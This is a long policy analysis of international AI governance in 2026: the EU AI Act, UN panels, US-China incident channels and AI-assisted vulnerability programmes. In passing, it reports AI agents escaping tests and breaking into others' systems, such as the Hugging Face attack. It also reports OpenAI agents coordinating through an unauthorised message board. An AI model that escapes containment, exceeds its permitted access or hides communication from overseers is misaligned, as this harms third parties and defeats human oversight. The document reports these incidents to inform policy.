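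Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, according to one official, the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On this reading, the EU could punish a company after an escape but could not require a secure test environment beforehand. Bloomberg's sources suggested a broader reading, under which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If that is right, the EU could step in before a model escaped.

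The Act's wording gives some support to the broader reading, because it requires providers to address risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. However, this duty applies only to models that the Act covers. OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that such models may still fall under the Act.

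The Act's preamble exempts models that a company uses only internally, as long as they are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. An agent that breaks into other people's computers arguably does affect their rights, but it is unclear whether the Act covered the model before it escaped, and the EU's courts may have to decide. The answer matters a great deal for loss of control, because developers may use internal models to build better ones.

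Even if the Commission wins that argument, it will have trouble preventing incidents. Companies don't need its approval to train or release a model. The Commission learns about internal models mostly from the developers, and Virkkunen herself says the most advanced models are getting harder to evaluate. The Act also excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, much as Trager's plan does.

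The Commission supplemented the Act in July 2026 with an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. Virkkunen warned in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced AI can produce a working cyberattack in minutes or hours. An investigation that takes months cannot keep up with such attacks. The Act is probably strong enough to punish an escape that does damage in Europe, but it is probably not enough to stop one.

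### Effects outside Europe

Companies sometimes follow EU rules everywhere because it is cheaper than making a separate product for Europe. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect. Cakirtekin (2026), in *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*, reports that Virkkunen claimed in August that international companies take EU rules into account and that Europe is therefore helping to set the standards for AI. This makes sense for safety testing, because a developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before selling it in Europe has also tested the model it sells elsewhere.

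It is harder to show that the Act caused any particular change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the code of practice existed, so signing it may have committed them largely to what they already did. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) points out that when Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners, it did the sort of thing the code recommends. But Anthropic said it wanted to reduce misuse and give defenders time to prepare, and it might well have done the same without a European law.

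The best evidence so far on how well the EU's rules work comes from the summaries of training data that companies have had to publish for new models since August 2025. A year later, according to Mondaq, more than 30 companies had neither published one nor taken part in the AI Office's informal talks. The Office may get better results now that it can fine companies, but the legal duty alone did not change what many of them did.

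Other countries have also passed or proposed laws that treat AI as a product and regulate its safety. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog mentions laws in South Korea and Vietnam and proposals in Canada and Brazil. Some of these governments probably borrowed from the EU, but a similar approach can come from older product-safety law that many countries share.

Critics warn that companies will keep their products out of Europe. Some companies have done so, but the AI Act was not the main reason in the best-known cases. In 2024 Apple delayed AI features for European iPhones because of a competition law. The same year, Meta said it would withhold some new models because European regulation was unpredictable, after a dispute largely about privacy. Both decisions came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

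Washington's June restrictions on Anthropic's newest models caused Europe's most serious loss of access in 2026. President Macron responded by urging the United States to share its best AI (AP, *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI*, 2026). G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access so that they could strengthen their cyberdefences, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The EU can threaten to close its market to American companies, but closing it would deprive the EU's own cyberdefenders of models they want.

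American pressure could also weaken enforcement. After the EU said it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Soares quotes researchers and civil-society groups who want the Commission to use its new powers anyway, because the system is credible only if it imposes penalties when appropriate. Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic would be the first real test of whether the Commission will use those powers.

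### What compliance costs

Mills reports that developers complain about the cost of the required evaluations. Few public figures exist for frontier models, but the Commission estimated the cost of the high-risk rules when it proposed the Act in 2021. It expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or about 5% to 9% of the system's price in total. The estimate is old, comes from the body that proposed the law, and covers rules that have not yet taken effect.

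Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a frontier developer needs 100 people to test models and deal with regulators, at €400,000 each per year. The total of €40 million a year is 0.1% of turnover for a €40 billion company, but a fifth of turnover for a rival with €200 million. A smaller company would need fewer people, though, and most small companies never train a model above the threshold. The cost is unlikely to drive the leading American developers out of Europe, but it could make it harder for a European start-up to catch up with them.

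Delaying a release could cost a company more than staff do. If a company would earn €100 million a day from a new model, waiting two weeks to finish an evaluation costs it €1.4 billion, slightly more than the maximum fine in the earlier example. The Act doesn't impose a waiting period, so the company loses this money only if it cannot finish its safety work before the model is otherwise ready for release.

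### Market access and the Paris Call

Macron wants to use market access more forcefully. On 9 November 2026 he brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, in Paris and online. In a post quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), he said they had agreed on better independent assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and holding developers accountable.

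The resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI Security, calls for common technical standards, publication of non-sensitive test results, and ways to shut models down when necessary. The news site Arab48 reports that the first signatories were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but did not initially sign, and the list of participants included no official EU representative.

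Later that month, in a video message to a summit in Barbados, Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He also argued that companies should have to agree to the Call's principles to get market access, dpa-AFX reports. His proposal resembles LaForge and Orr's plan for middle powers to admit only companies that accept testing and audits.

Within the EU, the proposal would need a new law or an amendment to the AI Act, because France cannot close the single market by itself. It is also unclear how much the proposal would add, since anyone who sells a frontier model in Europe already has to assess its risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they have signed anything. The Call's demands for public test results and a means of shutdown go somewhat further than these duties. The proposal could make more difference if countries with no equivalent law, such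 as Canada, acted together.

A signature is also a weak condition. OpenAI and Anthropic signed within a day of the meeting, which suggests that the commitments were a small burden. Someone would have to check whether companies kept them, and in Europe the obvious candidate would be the AI Office, which has 38 safety staff. Requiring companies to pass an independent evaluation would be a much stronger condition, but it would be more likely to bring the EU into conflict with Washington.

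### Why Europe is a special case

The EU regulated AI through existing supranational institutions. European states began pooling some of their powers in the 1950s, and the EU's top court ruled in 1964 that European law takes precedence over national law. By the time of the AI Act, the EU already had that court, a single market, a parliament and a Commission used to fining large companies. A new global AI body would have none of these, and its members would differ far more in wealth, politics and military alliances than the EU's 27 states do.

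The member states also gave up less than it may seem, because Europe has few companies near the frontier apart from Mistral, and the Act mostly gives Brussels power over other countries' developers. To accept a similar arrangement, an American or Chinese government would have to let foreigners overrule it about some of its most valuable companies, which the French government has not done. The member states have not given up their own military AI either. The EU's experience is more relevant to countries like Australia that host no leading developers than to the United States or China.

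The EU's power over those developers depends on whether they want to do business in Europe. The Act might not cover a company that trained a dangerous model in California and never offered it to Europeans, at least until the model did damage in Europe. To stop such a company before then, the EU would need the US government's help.

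## The United Nations, the United States and China

Four years ago, five delegations mentioned AI in the UN General Assembly's annual debate. In September 2026, AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). This attention has produced a scientific panel, a yearly conference and several joint appeals, but no worldwide rule that a developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek would have to obey. The Council of Europe's convention comes closest, but it would bind only the states that ratify it.

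| Effort | Who takes part | Main output so far |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | A preliminary report and a brief on AI agents |
| UN Global Dialogue | 163 countries, plus companies and civil society | A summary by its chairs |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Joint tests of models |
| Leaders' call of September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at its launch | A request to explore a new institution |
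| US-China dialogue | Two governments | An agreement to set up a channel for incidents |
| Bridgetown summit | Governments, mostly concerned with poorer countries' needs | A call for investment |

### The scientific panel

The General Assembly created the scientific panel on AI by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Six months later it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, as WTOP reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Only the United States and Paraguay voted against them. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China.

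American diplomats complained that the selection of the panel's members was not transparent. Secretary-General António Guterres replied that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The members serve for three years and speak for themselves, not for their governments. Two are American and two are Chinese. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the EU's panel, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

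Guterres summarised the panel's first findings in July as three warnings, in a speech transcribed in United Nations' *Setting the Scene*:

- AI is spreading too fast for institutions built to govern machines that follow commands. It reached a billion people in two years, while the internet took 15.
- A few companies and countries hold most of the computing power, data and talent.
- Lies made with AI can now persuade people as well as the truth does, and people can dismiss real evidence as fake.

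This is useful for a minister who is new to the subject, but it is too general to help a regulator decide which models to restrict. The panel's second publication, a brief on AI agents, was more specific. It covered the Hugging Face attack and described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The brief came out in September, about two months after the attack. The UN's climate panel usually takes five to seven years between full assessments, but the speed of this brief makes the fear that a UN panel must be too slow look exaggerated, at least for short briefs on events that are already public.

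The larger problem is getting governments to listen to the panel. The United States is the most important one to convince because it hosts most of the leading developers, but it voted against the panel's membership before the panel had published anything.

### Meetings in Geneva

The Assembly's 2025 resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 60 ministers came, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Under the resolution, the Dialogue is meant to discuss policy and build consensus, and it does not negotiate treaties. Its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote their own summary of the areas of agreement.

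The preparations revealed a split that has persisted in the UN's work on AI. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online reports that governments put capacity-building first, meaning the skills, data and computing power that countries need to use AI at all, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' priority is understandable, because a country with no frontier developer and few data centres can do little about an escaped AI agent in California but can ask for help with computers and training.

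Guterres tried to offer something to both sides. He asked for common ways to test frontier systems and promised proposals for a Global Fund for AI. More than 20 countries had already nominated centres for a UN-backed network to share expertise. He also asked companies to voluntarily sign a pledge on child safety and publish the environmental footprint of their systems.

The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, ten months after its previous session, according to the United Nations. If open-weight models trail the frontier by about six months, a dangerous capability could appear just after one session and be free to download well before the next.

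Stokel-Walker reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for communications technology, said binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. That same week, the ITU helped launch a different body, the AI for Good Global Commission, to widen access and build trust. Its 40 or so members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but not the American or Chinese government. The UN modelled it on a broadband commission founded in 2010. After 15 years of that commission's advocacy, about a quarter of the world's population is still offline.

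### Standards and testing

Technical standards get much less attention than summits but may have more effect. In March 2025 the ITU adopted what it calls the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. A Chinese state-backed research academy is leading the effort to turn it into a working test system. ITU standards are voluntary. But under World Trade Organization rules, governments are generally expected to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a test like this can become part of national law without a treaty on AI.

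This gives some influence to whoever takes part. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU group on cybersecurity standards, told the Geneva summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his Chinese colleagues have planned and organised for it. It matters little who wrote the resulting tests if they are good. But if they mostly measure whether a model is useful or politically acceptable, a government could adopt an international standard without learning whether its AI can break into a power grid.

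The best-qualified testers work outside the UN. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In an early exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to see how much differences in method changed the results. Such work is necessary because a common safety standard is of little use if two competent laboratories can test the same model and disagree about whether it passes.

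In late 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The change probably helped keep the Trump administration in the network, and testing could continue under either name. The network still cannot make a company hand over a model, and China is not a member, so a Chinese developer can release a leading open-weight model before any member has seen it.

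### Appeals from leaders

Finland and Norway launched a call on 21 September, and the President of the Republic of Finland published the full text. The leaders who signed it want a new institution and mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents and every region to have access to expertise. The 22 signatories included Germany and countries outside Europe such as Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

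However, the absences at the launch matter more. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India, South Korea and Brazil had not signed. Of the four suppliers to the chip industry that Trager's trade restrictions depend on, only the Netherlands had. The call remains open to other leaders, and some of the missing governments support similar ideas. France launched its own Paris Call in November, and five of the first six countries to sign it had already signed the September call. The same fairly small group of willing states seems to be behind much of this activity.

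Two days after the September call, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI, including loss of control. At the meeting, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face called for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). The United States and China took opposite positions on what the Council should do.

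Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' appeals but thought them insufficient. He asks every country to adopt four measures immediately, without waiting for an international agency: licensing before development and release, criminal liability for executives, a halt to AI that improves itself, and closing markets to companies that fail basic safety requirements. A medium-sized country could adopt most of these now, though only countries with frontier developers could enforce the halt directly.

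The Bridgetown summit in Barbados, which ended on 23 November, gave poorer countries a larger role. Guterres asked member states there to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said the participants wanted support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. The summit's formal product, the Bridgetown Call to Action, calls on governments and investors to put more money into AI capacity in the Global South.

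A year is very little time for 193 states to agree, and Guterres will not be there to push them, because his term ends on 31 December 2026. The chip pools look more achievable because a few governments or foundations could pay for one without anyone else's consent. A country with its own computing power could at least run defensive tools and test open-weight models itself.

### The American case against global governance

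The United States has given the UN several different reasons for refusing, and they are not equally good.

When the Assembly approved the scientific panel's members, the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace called the panel an overreach and said that AI governance was not a matter for the UN "to dictate". This objection is weak because the panel's forty scientists write reports and cannot dictate anything. It would be a serious objection to an agency with power to license or inspect, but nobody had put such an agency to a vote.

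Lovelace also argued that international bodies may come under the influence of authoritarian governments that want to use AI for surveillance. This concern has some basis, since Chinese institutions lead important parts of the ITU's work, and any body with universal membership will include governments that spy on their own citizens. But staying away doesn't solve the problem, because when American officials and companies neglect a standards body, the governments they distrust gain more influence over it.

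In September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The ozone agreements did grow from cooperation into binding cuts, and Trager hopes for something similar from his standards body, so a government that is sure it doesn't want stronger measures has a reason to refuse modest ones. But by refusing, it also gives up early agreements that it might want for themselves, such as one on reporting incidents.

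President Trump objects to global regulation of AI because he thinks the United States is winning. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September, he told reporters the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also called AI "almost completely good", but said it has some bad elements and needs watching.

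His estimate of the lead is roughly twice the one from 80,000 Hours. But the case for restraint depends on the chance that the leader's own AI causes a disaster, and even a correct estimate of the lead would show only who is ahead.

The United States still accepts some rules and some cooperation. Lovelace said the administration would work with "like-minded nations". At home, an accord with the White House commits several leading companies to appoint outside auditors by 31 December, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. The American position has consistently been that Washington should decide what its companies do and choose its own partners. That leaves room for a US-led forum or a deal with Beijing, but very little for a body in which other governments can outvote the United States.

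### What China wants

China supports a central role for the UN. At the Security Council in September, it called for restrictions on AI and close cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that opposition to global rules was part of an attempt by "some major powers" to keep their technological superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony, according to the Russian news site CNews. Xi made the safety argument more gently in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he said China and the United States should communicate and coordinate to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control.

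China may well be sincere about this. Since 2023 it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, so it already accepts that developers need supervision. But a UN role also suits its interests. China usually has more support than the United States among developing countries in the General Assembly, and a limit on frontier development would hurt the leading country most. General statements in favour of control also commit China to little. Letting foreigners examine its companies' models and training would be a harder test of its sincerity, and Chatham House thinks China could not accept that.

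China has also proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang put it forward at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and China offered to host its headquarters there. Xi promoted the idea at that year's APEC summit in South Korea. Chinese officials presented it mainly as a way to share technology and coordinate rules, with particular attention to developing countries. It is closer to proposed bodies that would distribute AI than to those that would inspect it. As an intergovernmental organisation, it could leave each member free to regulate AI as it liked.

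It could still affect safety, because it competes with Western proposals for members. Altman's US-led forum would offer access to top models, but this is less attractive to a country that can download a Chinese open-weight model six months later with no conditions, and perhaps get help from Shanghai in running it. Some countries will still want the newest models, particularly for cyberdefence. For the rest, free alternatives weaken any scheme that trades access for compliance, whether the United States, the EU or a UN agency runs it.

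### A channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have agreed on one practical step, a channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that their talks produced a proposal for a system through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi endorsed a channel at their Washington summit a few days later and agreed to a continuing dialogue.

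The two governments published nearly identical descriptions of their dialogue, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The main difference is that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", while Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. The White House's name could confuse people who follow the debate over banning superintelligence. The administration also uses "SI" for ordinary AI, so the name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about machines that surpass humans.

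Such a channel is meant to stop an accident from looking like an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would reassure the other if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and enters the control system of a Chinese port. For a warning to help, the company has to notice and tell the US government, which then has to decide that the event counts as an incident and call Beijing, and Chinese officials have to believe the warning.

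Each of these steps could fail. In the Medicare case, a hotline between governments would have saved no time unless OpenAI had told Washington sooner, so the hotline also needs domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents to their own governments. The definition of an incident is also unsettled. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks whether it would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the hotline.

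The hardest part may be convincing the other side, because a state that had attacked deliberately could also blame a rogue agent. The caller might have to share logs that show what the agent was doing, and those could reveal how the model works or how the company secures it. The two sides could agree in advance on a limited set of records to exchange, such as times, network addresses and the instructions the agent had received, since agreeing on this after an incident would be much harder.

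A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Through regular low-level contact, officials could learn whom to trust and what a normal report looks like.

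The United States and China have barely begun to hold regular talks on AI. China's Commerce Ministry says the first AI dialogue took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only in that format, since the Biden administration had held official talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024. There seems to have been no second round of those talks before Trump took office. Linking the dialogue to trade gives it senior leaders and a regular schedule, but also exposes it to trade disputes. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

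Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The next round was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, but it is unclear whether it took place. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November appears to have produced one agreement. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this into a written statement, so its scope is not publicly known. In 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed on a narrower principle, human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their published accounts.

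The two presidents are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of major economies, which Trump is hosting at his golf resort near Miami. The United States named three themes for its G20 presidency: cutting regulation, securing energy supplies and promoting new technologies. These themes make a general agreement on AI safety rules unlikely at the summit, but a private meeting could still settle details of the incident channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, but considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

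### A vote that split the UN

On 24 November, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution about AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which takes its figures from the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian reports give 42. The full Assembly is due to vote in December, and the resolution will be a non-binding recommendation if it passes.

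According to the Russian site 72news, the draft's title offers support for the functioning of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, whose contentious parts concern who owns the technology. Russia and its co-sponsors oppose the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations and want wider access for developing countries, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The draft leaves out military AI.

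China, India, Brazil, Egypt and Iran voted for a text that affirms the UN's role in discussing AI. India and China together have over a third of the world's people. The United States, Japan, Switzerland and Norway were among the countries that voted against the text, although Norway had just asked UN members to explore an institution for frontier AI.

This makes sense once one looks at what each government wanted from the UN.

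- *Access.* Cuba said that developing countries needed a real part in creating AI and setting its rules. Zambia shared the concern but abstained, because nobody had secured the money for poor countries to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue.
- *Limits on American power.* The draft names no company. But if a handful of firms and countries dominate AI, most of the firms are American, and Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said its supporters did not want a few states and corporations to dictate their digital future.
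- *Safety.* The September call asks for testing, verification and shared incident reports. In the published accounts of the Russian draft, there is little about any of these.

Many of the objections were about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft would influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussion had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Britain complained that the text lacked consensus. The United States went further and said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It would therefore be wrong to count the 57 as opponents of any UN role. Some would probably support a differently worded resolution from a different sponsor.

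In February, 117 countries voted for a neutral scientific panel, including the European states that rejected Russia's text in November. This suggests that a draft combining safety testing with money for poorer countries might win back that majority. The United States voted no both times and would probably do so again, and a majority in the Assembly cannot make it change its laws.

States have made even less progress on military AI. Guterres calls autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and wants international law to ban them. In late November the UN postponed until 2028 its discussion of regulating AI-based weapons, according to the Russian newspaper Vzglyad, as cited by 72news. Russia says it sees no need for further limits on military AI. By 2028, armies may have built their plans around such weapons, which would make a ban harder to negotiate.

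### What polls can and cannot tell

The public seems to favor international rules on AI much more than governments do. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, both rich and poor. About three-quarters thought that international laws should play a part in regulating AI.

Support falls when the question names a regulator. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. An international body without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the leading developers, but including them would give power to governments that most respondents did not trust with it.

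Neither survey described the drawbacks of an actual international body. A person can sincerely want international AI laws and still object to foreign inspectors, a delay in new medicines or a Chinese vote on what American companies may build. A pollster trying to measure feasibility would have to describe the body's powers, members and drawbacks, then ask again after respondents had heard the opposing arguments. People also tend to agree with proposals that sound sensible, and they may hold these opinions too weakly for them to affect how they vote.

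Even firm public support may not be enough for the United States to ratify a treaty. Ratification needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can block it. In 1999, polls found that about four in five Americans supported a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. The Senate rejected it that October by 51 votes to 48, and the United States still has not ratified it. Opponents doubted that inspectors could detect small secret tests and worried that American weapons would become unreliable without testing. A treaty on frontier AI would face similar objections, because small training runs are hard to detect and many senators would fear losing the American lead.

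## How adaptation has worked so far

In 2026, defenders of computer systems could not wait for a treaty, because AI models had become good enough at hacking to threaten ordinary software within months. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave defenders early access to their best models to find security flaws. Both companies also discovered that their agents had broken into other people's systems during tests. The events of that year are the best evidence so far on whether societies can live with a dangerous capability instead of preventing it, although they mostly concern one kind of harm.

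### Project Glasswing

In April, Anthropic (2026) announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The ability came with the model's general skill at writing code, without specific training in hacking, so other developers could expect their next models to have it too. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and offered it to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It hoped that this arrangement, Project Glasswing, would let them repair their code before attackers had a comparable model.

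Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI* reports that the early finds include a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security and a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million for open-source security groups.

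Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. In June, Anthropic extended the offer to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

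Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Mythos flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 of these projects and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Security researchers, mostly from independent firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

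The backlog has since grown. The table covers open-source flaws of every severity. Its May figure comes from Shivam's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck*, and its later figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Date | Possible flaws found | Marked as fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
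| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 | 0.4% |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, calls this a "staggering failure". The table probably makes the project look worse than it was. It leaves out everything Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. People also had to check most flaws before Anthropic reported them, so the low share partly reflects Anthropic's own queue. In October Anthropic began offering a scanner that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, which may only move the queue to them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine.

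The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also objects that Anthropic asks people to trust its figures without seeing the details. Anthropic replies that details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, which is why the software industry usually waits 90 days before publishing them. This was a good reason for secrecy in May, but it is a weaker one in December for flaws that Mythos found in April.

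### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI chose to check users more and restrict the model less. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after the Glasswing announcement, describes a scheme for thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. It works roughly like this:

1. A person proves their identity, or an organisation applies for its security team.
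2. Once OpenAI approves them, its ordinary models refuse fewer of their requests about security.
3. Users who go through further checks can ask for a special model that refuses even less.
4. OpenAI monitors use, and may limit access where it can't see who is using the model or why.

Under the scheme's original rules, members still may not steal data, spread malicious software or test systems without permission. OpenAI also gave the special model to the American and British government institutes that test AI, so they could examine its abilities and safeguards.

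The two companies' approaches had different weaknesses. Anthropic could watch 50 large organisations fairly closely, but it left out most of the world's defenders. OpenAI reached many more defenders but had to vet them all. If it approved 5,000 people and one in a thousand was a criminal or had lost control of their account, five attackers would have access to the model.

By November OpenAI had a much stronger version. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model found 81 serious flaws in Firefox, even though Mozilla had already searched the browser with several generations of AI. Mozilla has fixed many of them. The model also produced working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity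 rating* adds that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown, and that OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. Sending a repair with each report should ease the bottleneck that slowed Glasswing, though a maintainer still has to check that the repair is safe.

The Linux search cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). That is about $1,300 per flaw, which is cheap for a software company but would also be cheap for a hostile government or a successful criminal gang with a similar model. The Firefox result suggests that defenders will have to repeat the search each time a better model appears.

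### Was the head start long enough?

It is hard to say exactly when Mythos's abilities became widely available. If open-weight models trail the frontier by about six months, they would have caught up around October. Commercial models could have ended the head start sooner. TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* reports that in late May Anthropic was already planning to release Mythos "in the coming weeks". By November some security researchers were complaining that OpenAI's limits on its ordinary tier for defenders held them back, while attackers had open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

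Six months was probably enough for companies that fix their own code, but it was not nearly enough for open-source projects. By late May, businesses using an ordinary Anthropic model had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic estimated that month that its scans had already found almost 3,900 real and serious flaws in open-source projects. Maintainers had fixed 202 flaws in the five months to early September. At that rate, 3,900 repairs would take about eight years, or four years if half of all repairs go unrecorded. A single repair takes only two weeks, so the projects are short of people to check and write repairs.

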